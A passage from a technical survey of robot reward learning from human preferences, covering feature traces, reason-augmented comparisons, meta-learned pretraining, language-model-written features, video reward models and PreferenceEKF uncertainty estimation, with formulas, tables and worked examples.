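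The researchers also admit that they had "almost 'engineered'" how participants saw the task by describing the two features beforehand. So it's unclear whether similarity questions would reveal a feature that nobody had mentioned, as they would need to in the case of the eager and patient drivers.

### Demonstrating one feature at a time

A person who knows which feature is missing can teach it directly, as in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. Bobu and colleagues call each lesson a feature trace. To teach distance from a laptop, the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in different directions and from different heights.

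The program assumes that the feature falls steadily along each trace. For any two states s and s′ in a trace, with s earlier, it trains a network so that

P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

is close to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to the feature values of single states instead of the rewards of whole trajectories. Another part of the loss pushes the starting points of all traces towards the same value, and does the same for the end points.

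A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. It gives much more information than a one-bit answer, but not 465 times more, because most of the pairs follow from the others and neighbouring states are nearly identical. A trace doesn't show whether the feature is good or bad, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies traces as purely supplementary, meaning the robot still needs preferences, demonstrations or corrections to learn a reward.

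On a real robot arm, an expert could teach height above the table or distance to a laptop with four traces. It took more traces to teach more complicated features, such as one that penalised being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. The network picked up spurious correlations when given both positions and orientations, so the researchers had to give it only one of the two. This meant somebody still had to know which inputs the feature depended on.

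Bobu and colleagues then taught entire rewards from scratch and compared the results with those of a neural network that learned from demonstrations alone. The two approaches did about equally well when the reward depended only on height above the table. When it depended on two or three features, teaching the features first gave better rewards and better behaviour.

The results were less clear when 12 people new to the method taught the features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. If the robot lacked only one feature, their teaching still led to a better reward than expert demonstrations did. When the robot had to learn every feature from them, there was no reliable advantage. The researchers blame the mouse interface, which they had to use because of the pandemic, and expect better results with a physical arm. In both cases the novices taught only the features, and an expert supplied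 the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights.

The patient driver could teach the missing feature by moving the car from well ahead of the other car to well behind it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a feature like comfort would be much harder to teach this way, because people may not know how to demonstrate it.

### Asking for the reason as well

Another option is to keep the comparison and ask why the person made it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which trajectory they preferred and which feature was most responsible. They model the second answer as

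P(f | w) = exp(β w_f |ψ_f|) / Σ exp(β w_i |ψ_i|)

where ψ_f is the difference between the trajectories in feature f, and the sum runs over all the features. A feature is a likely answer if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories. The formula works only for positive weights, since it makes a strongly disliked feature an unlikely reason.

In the example from the beginning, ψ = (0, 2.5, 0, −5.0), and a preference for the slower trajectory B gave odds of 84 to 16 in favour of the cautious driver over the hurried one. Suppose the person adds that distance to the other car was the reason. With β = 1, the cautious driver would give that reason with probability 0.88 and the hurried one with probability 0.15. The reply therefore raises the odds to about 97 to 3, and the person doesn't have to look at another trajectory.

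Basu and colleagues used seven handcrafted driving features, so asking a person to name one can add up to 2.8 bits of information to the one bit from the comparison. In simulation, this extra question led to the true reward faster. People in a lab study preferred the resulting car and the experience of training it. In a pilot, people also made more consistent comparisons when they had to give a reason. That may be because explaining a choice makes people think harder, or because the program chose pairs that differed in only a few features.

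*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people leave out. If someone chooses between two mushrooms by colour and shape, the program treats weight as irrelevant. It swaps the mushrooms' weights and adds the altered pair to its training data with the same answer. The paper's user study found no significant increase in effort compared with ordinary comparisons. But the inference can be wrong. The cautious driver mentioned only distance, so the program would swap the speeds of A and B. Training on both the original and altered pairs would then teach the program to ignore speed, although this driver gives it a weight of 0.4.

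Both methods rely on a list of known features, which reasons in ordinary language may not need. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduces ReCouPLe, which uses a pretrained language model to turn a reason into a vector e. It then splits the embedding of each trajectory into a part that lies along e,

(φ · e / ‖e‖²) e,

and a remainder. Training pushes the part along e to account for the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to the rewards of both trajectories, so that it can't influence the choice.

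Most comparisons may not need a reason. In a test that reversed a misleading correlation between size and colour, the model predicted 78% of choices correctly when a quarter of its training pairs had reasons, and 82% when all did. Without reasons, accuracy was 54% for a model trained on that task alone and 60% for one trained on two tasks. But a program generated all the reasons, and in this test each was the same sentence about the larger cube. People's reasons will be vaguer, and some will be wrong.

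Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected people's reasons as tags, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Their data contains 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. The reward network has a second output that predicts the tags, which should help it represent what people care about. The researchers also tried a simple penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes in reward between steps. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal safely, and how often three annotators preferred its behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. The weight is how much the learned reward counted alongside the task's own reward.

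| Reward trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Preferences and penalty | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped, but the penalty alone did at least as well as reasons alone in every column and required no effort from people. Adding reasons to the penalty improved only one of the four results.

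People can also describe the change they want. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person watches only one trajectory and says how the next should differ. If there are four features, the person can convey up to three bits of information by naming one and saying whether to increase or decrease it.

### Counting all the questions

Teaching features takes effort too. A method that needs only 70 preference answers doesn't save people effort if they have already answered hundreds of questions to teach it the features. The table lists what real or simulated people provided in the main experiments.

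| Experiment | To teach the features | To teach the reward | What the comparison method received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues, SIRL, user study | 100 similarity answers per person, pooled | 70 preferences per person | 70 preferences per person |
| Bobu and colleagues, SIRL, simulations | 100–1,000 similarity answers, shared by 20 rewards | 10–190 preferences per reward | as many preferences in place of the similarity answers, or none for the autoencoder and random embedding |
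| Bobu and colleagues, feature traces, three features | 30 traces | 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations |
| Nayak and colleagues | tags on each comparison | 350 comparisons | the same comparisons without tags |

Teaching the features first saved effort when the teacher was an expert. The robot received 33 lessons instead of 30, but feature traces are about half as long as demonstrations, so the total was roughly 1,100 recorded states compared with 1,900. The comparison was with demonstrations, so it doesn't show how many preference queries the traces would replace.

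The SIRL user study is less convincing on this point. Watching three trajectories probably takes about 50% longer than watching two, so 100 similarity questions take each person about as long as 150 comparisons. A fairer test would have given the random embedding 220 preference answers per person instead of 70. In the simulations, the preference-trained embeddings did get as many answers as SIRL, but those answers came from people with other rewards. The simulations therefore show that similarity questions are a good use of effort before the robot knows whose reward it will learn, but not that one person with one task should answer them.

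Teaching the features first could be worthwhile if many people share the result. If an embedding takes N similarity answers and reduces the number of comparisons each new person needs from K to M, it saves as many answers as it took after N / (K − M) people. With 1,000 similarity answers and a saving of 50 comparisons per person, that is 20 people, or 30 if a similarity question takes 50% longer than a comparison. A car company could easily reach that many users, but a family with one robot would need to teach it many different tasks, or use features that other people had already taught.

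These sums also assume that the embedding is good, which it may not be. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) extends triplets to camera images, and defines a robot's visual representation as aligned with a person's to the extent that the same images are similar in both. But Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, got poor results from a related method. They trained rewards on videos of three differently shaped agents pushing blocks, then tested them on a fourth. An end-to-end network trained on 5,000 synthetic comparisons ranked 85% of pairs correctly. An embedding trained on triplets ranked only 67% correctly, despite using far more data.

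This is only an indirect test of SIRL, because the triplets were based on rankings of videos from best to worst instead of judgments about which were alike. The reward was also just the distance to a goal in the embedding, with no preference queries to correct it. Mattson and colleagues suspect that the mixture of good and bad videos, or their choice of distance measure, may have caused the failure.

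Another of their methods also learned an embedding first, and it pushed blocks almost as well as the end-to-end network, using about 600 ratings instead of 5,000 comparisons. The program sorted the videos into 18 groups by quality, then learned to match similar moments within each group. It also had examples of the finished task, which the end-to-end network didn't use. Its ratings came from the true reward, and few people could sort videos into 18 levels of quality that reliably.

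## Taking features from earlier tasks and pretrained models

Data collected for other purposes may already contain much of what people would teach a robot about features. Some researchers propose learning most of the reward from this data, so that a new person answers only the few questions that remain.

Hejna and Sadigh present this as the opposite of looking for better questions, which was the aim of much of Sadigh's earlier work. They argue that methods that rely on choosing good questions need rewards too simple for realistic robot tasks, and that in practice they do little better than asking at random. The two studies they cite for the second claim aren't about robots. They would rather increase the supply of data by using earlier tasks. For example, a robot that has opened windows and drawers already has useful information about opening a door.

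### Learning where to start

Hejna and Sadigh use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) to search for starting weights that let a reward network learn a new task in a few training steps.

Let ψ stand for the network's weights, and let Dᵢ be a set of answered comparisons from earlier task i. L(ψ, Dᵢ) is the usual cross-entropy loss on those answers. One step of training on task i would change the weights to ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), where α is the size of the step. Pretraining repeats the update

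ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

where β is a second step size. The sum contains the loss on each task after a step of training on that task, so the update doesn't require ψ itself to be a good reward for anything.

A network with a single weight ψ shows the difference this makes. Suppose the loss is 2(ψ − 1)² on task 1 and ½ψ² on task 2, and the step size α is 0.2. Ordinary pretraining would minimise the sum of the two losses, which gives ψ = 0.8. One gradient step then takes the weight to 0.96 for task 1 and 0.64 for task 2, for a total loss of 0.208. MAML gives ψ = 0.2, and one step takes the weight to 0.84 for task 1 and 0.16 for task 2, for a total loss of 0.064. MAML can start closer to task 2's optimum because task 1's loss is steeper, so one step still takes the weight most of the way to task 1's optimum.

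When a new task begins, the program asks a round of questions and trains the network on the answers, starting from the pretrained weights. After each later round, it resets the network to the pretrained weights and trains on all the answers so far. Hejna and Sadigh also tried continuing from the latest weights, as PEBBLE does. This generally did better than PEBBLE, which has no pretraining, but not as well as resetting each time.

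### Ten earlier tasks and 1.5 million comparisons

The main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on 10 tasks and tested on six others. They allowed 200 answers for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. These budgets are about a twentieth of the largest that PEBBLE had used. The robot still reached close to 100% success on every task except pressing a button, where it didn't match a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers. Halving the budget made little difference on three of the tasks.

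The ten earlier tasks supplied 1.5 million comparisons. Each task had 25 variations with different object and goal positions, and each variation had 6,000 comparisons. A synthetic labeller answered them all using the benchmark's handwritten reward functions. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that if there are no reward functions but the robot already has a policy for each task, the program could assume that each policy's behaviour is the best for its own task. For opening a drawer, for example, it would prefer the drawer-opening policy's behaviour to any other policy's.

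People also answered the questions. One person who knew the benchmarks well gave 36 answers for moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 for reaching with a two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. Each task took between 22 minutes and about an hour, during which the person trained four policies side by side. With the same number of answers, PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window. Pretraining helped all four users compared on the reaching task, although performance fell when less than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

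The last test used a real Franka Panda arm. The program learned the rewards and policies in simulation, from synthetic answers, and the researchers then moved the policies to the robot. The table shows how far from the goal the arm or block ended up on average, in centimetres, and the distance Hejna and Sadigh defined as success.

| Task | With pretraining | PEBBLE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
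| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| Pushing a block, first goal | 18.8 | 28.0 | 5 |
| Pushing a block, second goal | 5.6 | 17.3 | 5 |

Pretraining brought the robot closer in all four cases, but none of the averages meets the definition of success. Some of the error probably comes from moving out of simulation. The cameras also seem to have located the block more accurately near the second goal.

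### When the earlier tasks mislead

Pretraining worked less well when a person's answers were used to teach the robot to close a door. The robot can close it by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made real progress without any earlier data. The pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh call this over-regularisation, meaning the earlier tasks kept the reward too close to what had worked before. You might well prefer a robot that uses the handle, but the reward would then be right because of the earlier tasks, not your answers.

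The same could happen to the eager driver. If the earlier data came from drivers who all cared about speed and distance but not about who passes first, the network would start from a reward that leaves out relative position, and a few answers might not change it. If many of those drivers did care about who passes first, a few answers could be enough to tell whether this driver does too.

Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones, but they didn't test such a task. In one of their tests, a simulated cheetah learned to run at 1.5 metres per second from about 100 answers, but pretraining had covered ten other speeds, including 1.25 and 1.75. The designer decides which earlier tasks to include and where their labels come from. The designer also chooses the inputs, because every task has to share the same state and action space.

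### Pretrained image embeddings

Pictures and videos from the internet are less closely related to a robot's task, but there are far more of them. A network trained on them turns a camera image into an embedding, and the simplest reward is how close that embedding is to the embedding of a goal. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 robot reward models, including several of this kind. VIP compares the current image with an image of the goal. VLM-RM scores how well the image matches a sentence. LIV uses an embedding that covers both images and language. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), LIV learns this embedding from videos with no record of actions.

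None of these methods needs answers from the person, but the designer still picks the embedding and describes the goal. The reward can only reflect differences that the embedding preserves. A similarity score for a whole image can average away a small but important change. It can also penalise necessary detours, such as an arm backing away from an object to get a better grip.

Embeddings can transfer badly to new robots and environments. *RoboValue* (2026) measured the correlation between a model's score and the order of the frames in a video. This correlation should be high when the robot makes steady progress. LIV's correlation was 0.14 with unfamiliar robots and 0.06 in unfamiliar environments. For Robometer, a newer model trained on robot videos, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.81.

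An embedding can also replace φ in a linear reward, as the Stanford blog post suggested, with the weights learned from preferences. This keeps the formula simple but adds many weights. By the Cramér-Rao bound given earlier, if the ψ vectors stay the same length, the minimum number of answers for a given error per weight grows in proportion to the number of features. An embedding of 512 numbers would then need at least 128 times as many answers as the car's four features. An accurate prior belief that most of the weights are near zero would reduce this number.

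Another option is to freeze the embedding and train a small network on top of it. Rewarding DINO does this with image and text features, and the survey reports that it ranks states much as analytic rewards do. But it was trained on analytic rewards, so someone had to write reward formulas for the training tasks.

### Features written by a language model

A language model can write the formulas instead. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces EARS, which starts with a short description of the task and the available measurements. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro hold a structured conversation, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They list objectives that people might have, drop any that the measurements can't capture, and write a short Python function for each of the rest. For pandemic lockdown rules,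 the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The model also estimates the range of each feature's total over a trajectory.

EARS then learns a weight for each feature from preference queries about imaginary trajectories. Each query compares two lists of feature totals, which the program draws at random from each feature's range. For the car, one list might have −1 for speed and −3 for distance to the other car, and the other −3 for speed and −1 for distance, with everything else equal. The difference between them is ψ = (0, 2, 0, −2), and the program doesn't have to search for controls that would produce it. That search was the slow part of the 2018 method. The program generates many pairs that differ in at most two features and asks about the one whose answer is most uncertain.

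Some of these lists describe trajectories that could never happen. A linear reward can still be learned from them, but it's less clear that people can answer questions about them, because they would see numbers instead of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't tested EARS with human answers, which they call an open question.

EARS was tested in simulations of lockdown rules, insulin doses and highway traffic, with two correct rewards for each. The score is the rank correlation between the learned and correct rewards over 500 real trajectories, so 1 means both rewards rank the trajectories in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. On the two insulin rewards, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71. When the program used the simulator's 96 raw measurements as features instead, it scored 0.44 and 0.07, because it repeatedly generated questions about measurements that didn't matter.

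These scores probably overstate how well EARS performs. The synthetic labeller had to judge imaginary trajectories, which the correct reward can't score directly. The researchers therefore fitted a substitute to the correct ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for the test. Learning each reward also required 2,000 answers, many more than one person would want to give.

In a second set of tests, which avoids the first problem, a language model answered the questions after reading a description like one a careful person might write. On the insulin reward that puts health first, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the whole reward from the same description scored 0.27. EARS did worse on a traffic reward that balances speed against safe distances, which is the closest of the six to the driving example. It scored about zero, while writing the whole reward directly scored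 0.27. Even with an unrealistically detailed description, EARS reached only 0.20.

### Handcrafted features with a different author

EARS fixes its formulas before the first question, so its features are still handcrafted, but by a language model instead of a person. They keep the strengths of a short list of labelled weights, but also its weakness, which is that answers can't add a feature the list leaves out, such as who passes ahead. The language model also has to choose constants, such as the −30 in the car's lane-keeping formula, which may not suit everyone.

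Language models mainly change the cost of writing a new feature list. Few companies would pay an engineer to write features for each customer, but a language model could do it in minutes and rewrite them if they turned out badly. ALGAE and FLEX already revise their features after a demonstration or a correction, so "handcrafted" no longer describes those features well. EARS writes its list only once, so it is a cheaper version of handcrafting.

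People still decide what the sensors measure and how to describe the task, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the linear form. Since a language model learns mostly from text, it may have less trouble with an unfamiliar robot than with a person who has unusual preferences. The model is likely to list objectives that people often write about, so it may miss preferences that nobody has written down, which may be the ones that most need asking about.

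### Reward models trained on robot videos

The largest recent efforts train one reward model for many robots and tasks. Most start with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and train it further on robot videos paired with instructions. The resulting model scores how well the robot in a new video carries out a new instruction.

A shortage of failures makes this harder, because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created failures from successes by changing the instruction that went with a video or by cutting the video off early. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. The RoboReward models score a complete attempt from 1 to 5. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

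No task description in the test set had appeared in training. The larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models compared, but its error was 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. The researchers then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks that weren't in the training data. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
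|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person marking each success | 75% | 90% |

Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per task. Using RoboReward to judge the attempts instead required no human answers but lowered performance.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which Bıyık also co-authored, trains one of these models on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. From successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict progress, defined as t/T for frame t of T. It also learns to predict which of two videos shows an instruction carried out better, using comparisons that a program generates. The program ranks successes above failures, videos that match the instruction above those that don't, and videos played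 forwards above those that partly rewind. These comparisons have the same form as preferences, but nobody had to give a personal opinion.

The main test used 976 new trajectories from three institutions, including three kinds of robot or hand absent from training. Robometer's rank correlation with the correct order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, and replacing the pretrained vision-language model with a different network gave 0.01. The pretrained model's general knowledge therefore seems essential, even with a million robot trajectories to train on.

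On a real robot, training with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. Training with RoboReward raised it to only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object.

Robometer can also adapt to unfamiliar data, much as Hejna and Sadigh's network did. On a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, further training raised its rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.79. The original vision-language model reached only 0.07 with the same training. But this training used 11,000 trajectories, far more data than the few answers Hejna and Sadigh's network needed.

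### Progress and the clock

Progress labels based on time are easy to produce, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses them for videos from 24 sources. These labels are correct only if a robot is always closer to finishing than it was a moment ago, which isn't true when it drops something. The survey includes a benchmark of 1,117 real robot videos, many with failures, and tests 27 models on it. Robometer detected only 26% of the moments when a robot lost progress, and only 18% of the losses it reported were real. No model detected lost progress reliably. Models had particular trouble when a robot put an object down neatly in the wrong place, and none could report that the camera didn't show enough to judge.

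The usual correlation with time doesn't reveal this, because a program that ignored the video and output only the elapsed time would score a perfect 1. LIV's low scores are still a bad sign, but Robometer's high ones are less impressive than they look. The best models were much better at ranking complete attempts. The tenth of attempts that Robometer scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random sample of the same size would.

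Robot-specific training may also matter less as general models improve. *D&A* (2026) separates describing a video from assessing it, and uses an ordinary vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash, with no extra training. It matched Robometer and RoboReward overall. In one example, it distinguished a success from a similar-looking failure, while Robometer scored both alike and RoboReward scored the failure as a success. A real robot trained with it to handle a banana and leave an ice-cream cone alone reached 100% success in about 90 minutes.

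With any of these models, the designer's main decision is how to word the instruction. "Change lanes" should give the eager and patient drivers the same score, since both finish the manoeuvre. "Change lanes behind the other car" would separate them, but then the designer has already put the missing feature into words. Comparisons are still useful for preferences that people can't easily describe. A general model's score could serve as the prior in a residual reward like that of Cao and colleagues, so a person's answers would be needed only to learn the correction. The robot experiments with RoboReward and Robometer measured whether the robot completed its task, so they don't show how many answers it would take to learn that correction.

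## Estimating the uncertainty of a neural reward model

Computing information gain requires comparing the predictions of many reward functions that fit the answers so far. Sampling such functions is easy for a linear model with four weights but hard for a network with 5,377 parameters.

A single trained network's prediction combines two kinds of uncertainty. If it predicts a 50% chance that a driver will prefer A to B, the driver may be indifferent, or the network may have had too few answers to learn which one the driver likes. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, call the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. Information gain is meant to count only epistemic uncertainty, but it does so only if the sampled networks differ where the answers leave the driver's preferences unclear.

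### Four ways to sample plausible networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points, like the three that Christiano and colleagues used. Each member must be trained, so ensembles are usually small, and their members can be too alike. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people preferred. The copies started out identical except for their final layers. Their disagreement correlated only weakly with the size of their errors (a rank correlation of at most 0.36), and choosing questions by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random.

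*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for language reward models, points out another problem. Two networks can agree on every comparison and still give very different rewards, because adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which option is preferred. Training therefore has to pull the rewards towards a common centre, or the program has to measure how much the networks disagree about comparisons instead of rewards.

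Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, and repeating this gives many different predictions from one trained network. The designer chooses what share of units to switch off, a choice that *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) criticises as arbitrary. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating the training data leaves the spread of predictions unchanged, so if a driver gave the same ten answers a hundred times, dropout would show as much uncertainty as after the first ten.

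The Laplace approximation starts from the best-fitting parameters, θ̂, and measures how sharply the training loss rises as they change. A parameter that can move a long way without raising the loss is uncertain. The resulting belief is a Gaussian distribution,

N(θ̂, H⁻¹)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This requires only one trained network, and *Laplace Redux* (2021) found it competitive with more popular methods at a low computational cost. But H has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 29 million entries for our network. The Gaussian also describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, while very different networks may fit the answers equally well.

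Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, reduce the size of H by applying the approximation only to small matrices that they add to a language model during fine-tuning. They then subtract a multiple of the reward's standard deviation from each response's score, which penalizes responses whose reward is uncertain.

Last-layer sampling freezes every layer except the final one. The reward is then w · φ again, where the frozen layers compute φ, so the methods for linear rewards still work. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) used this approach for Atari games and drew 100,000 samples of w in five minutes on a laptop.

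These samples don't capture uncertainty about the features. If the frozen layers don't represent which car is in front, every sampled reward will assign 50% to each answer to the lane-swapping question that separates the eager and patient drivers. The question's information gain will then be zero, as it was with the four handcrafted features.

### A belief about 200 numbers

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, allows uncertainty in every layer but limits the ways in which the layers can change together. It builds on Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy (2021), in *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits*, who applied the same idea to problems such as recommending films. Earlier researchers had found that a network often trains well even when its parameters can move in only a few hundred directions. In symbols,

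θ = Az + θ\*

Here θ contains all the network's parameters, θ\* is a fixed starting point, and each column of A is a direction in which the parameters can move. The vector z specifies how far to move in each direction. PreferenceEKF normally uses 200 directions, and a single number in z can affect every layer.

The method works as follows:

1. The person answers eight warm-up questions. The program trains the network on these answers for 420 small steps, ignores the first 20, and saves the parameters at every second step after that. This gives 200 snapshots, the last of which becomes θ\*.
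2. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions in which the snapshots vary. These become the columns of A.
3. The program starts with a Gaussian belief about z, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.07 in each direction.
4. It draws 100 values of z from this belief and converts each into a full network. Using the networks' predictions, it calculates the information gain of questions in a pool of 150,000 and asks the best one.
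5. An extended Kalman filter updates the belief after the answer, and the program returns to step 4.

The belief's covariance matrix has 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries instead of 29 million. But eight answers largely determine which directions the network can move in for the rest of training.

Engineers use Kalman filters to track things like aircraft from noisy measurements. In PreferenceEKF, the filter tracks z, and each answer is a measurement. The extended Kalman filter replaces a curved relationship, such as the logistic function, with a straight line near the current estimate.

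Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the belief, and let y be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 if they choose B. With the scale constant β set to 1, the update is

Σ⁻ = Σ + U

ŷ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

J = ŷ(1 − ŷ)(∇R(A) − ∇R(B))ᵀ

S = JΣ⁻Jᵀ + V

K = Σ⁻Jᵀ / S

μ_new = μ + K(y − ŷ)

Σ_new = Σ⁻ − KSKᵀ

U adds a variance of 0.0001 in each direction, which helps prevent overfitting. ŷ is the network's prediction at the current mean, and J measures how much ŷ would change with each number in z. V is the noise in the answer, set to 0.07. S combines that noise with the uncertainty about z, and K determines how far the mean moves.

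The difference ∇R(A) − ∇R(B) has the same role as ψ in a linear reward. Near the current estimate, the program treats the network as a linear reward with 200 features. Unlike handcrafted features, these change whenever the estimate changes.

### One answer, worked through

In the lane-swapping question, trajectory A passes ahead and B passes behind. Suppose z is a single number and R(A) − R(B) = 4z. The eager driver's true z is 0.25, which makes passing ahead worth one extra point, and the patient driver's is −0.25.

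At the start, μ = 0 and Σ = 0.07, so the network predicts 50%. Its uncertainty about z makes the question useful, however. Values of z within one standard deviation of the mean give probabilities from 0.26 to 0.74, and the question's information gain is about 0.15 bits. If the person answers A, the update is:

- Σ⁻ = 0.07 + 0.0001 = 0.0701
- J = 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1
- S = 0.0701 + 0.07 = 0.1401
- K = 0.0701 / 0.1401 ≈ 0.50
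- μ_new = 0 + 0.50 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- Σ_new = 0.0701 − 0.50² × 0.1401 ≈ 0.035

The variance has halved, and the network now predicts a 73% chance of A. In practice, Zhou and Biyik redraw the straight line five times for each answer, which would put the new mean at about 0.23.

This is a large change for one answer. Applying Bayes' rule directly to the Bradley-Terry model would move the mean to only about 0.11 and leave a variance of 0.057. The filter moves the mean further because its assumed noise variance is 0.07, whereas an answer with a 50% chance of being A has a variance of 0.25.

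When predictions are already confident, the filter has the opposite problem and reacts too little to a surprising answer. If the mean were 1 and the variance 0.035, the network would predict A with 98% probability. An answer of B would then lower the mean by only about 0.04, compared with about 0.14 under the Bradley-Terry model. The smaller update limits the damage from a mistaken click but also makes a confident error harder to correct.

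Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. When V was too small and the initial variance too large, predictions improved over the first few questions and then got steadily worse. Someone using the method on a new task might therefore need extra answers to tune it.

### Better predictions, mostly from the model

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and last-layer sampling. Their 12 tasks used stored data from walking and running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and maze navigation. They gave each method the eight warm-up answers and then 60 more, and ran every test with 12 random seeds. A synthetic labeller answered the questions and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong.

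The score was the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of 3,000 held-out answers. Always predicting 50% scores −0.69, and perfect prediction scores 0. The table compares the rescaled areas under the learning curves, so a method scores well if it predicts well throughout the 60 questions. "Active" means the program chose questions by information gain.

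| Method | Gain from active over random questions | p-value | Active PreferenceEKF's lead over the active method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – | – |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.064 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 | < 0.001 |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four other methods and performed about as well as last-layer sampling. Choosing its questions actively rather than at random added only about 0.01. With random questions, it still led the active ensemble by about 0.04 and roughly matched active last-layer sampling. Most of its advantage therefore comes from how it represents and updates the reward, not from active question selection.

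One reason may be that PreferenceEKF overfits less. Its predictions were often much better than the other methods' right after the warm-up, before the program had chosen any questions. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the other methods fit the eight warm-up answers too closely, while PreferenceEKF uses the warm-up training mainly to find its directions.

The number of sampled networks explains less of PreferenceEKF's advantage. PreferenceEKF used 100 and the ensemble five, but PreferenceEKF still did best when every method used five. In a smaller test with three seeds, enlarging the ensemble from five networks to 100 raised its final score from −0.52 to −0.31, not far from PreferenceEKF's −0.26. If computing time doesn't matter, training a large ensemble may therefore give predictions similar to PreferenceEKF's.

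How questions were scored also mattered. Zhou and Biyik tried two alternatives to information gain: the variance of the sampled networks' predictions, and the total uncertainty of their average prediction. Information gain was the only criterion that made active questions at least as good as random ones for all five methods, counting dropout's small loss as a tie. Total uncertainty has the same flaw as volume removal, since it doesn't subtract the person's own uncertainty.

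### Speed and the resulting behaviour

An active run of PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes on average, or 12 seconds per question, compared with about an hour for the ensemble, six hours for Laplace and 13 hours for last-layer sampling. With random questions, PreferenceEKF took ten minutes, so choosing each question added only about two seconds.

Much of the time PreferenceEKF saves comes from using each answer only once. The other methods retrained on all the answers so far after every question, because otherwise they could forget earlier ones. When Zhou and Biyik cut their training to match PreferenceEKF's computing budget, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn the preferences. Last-layer sampling still worked, but more slowly than PreferenceEKF.

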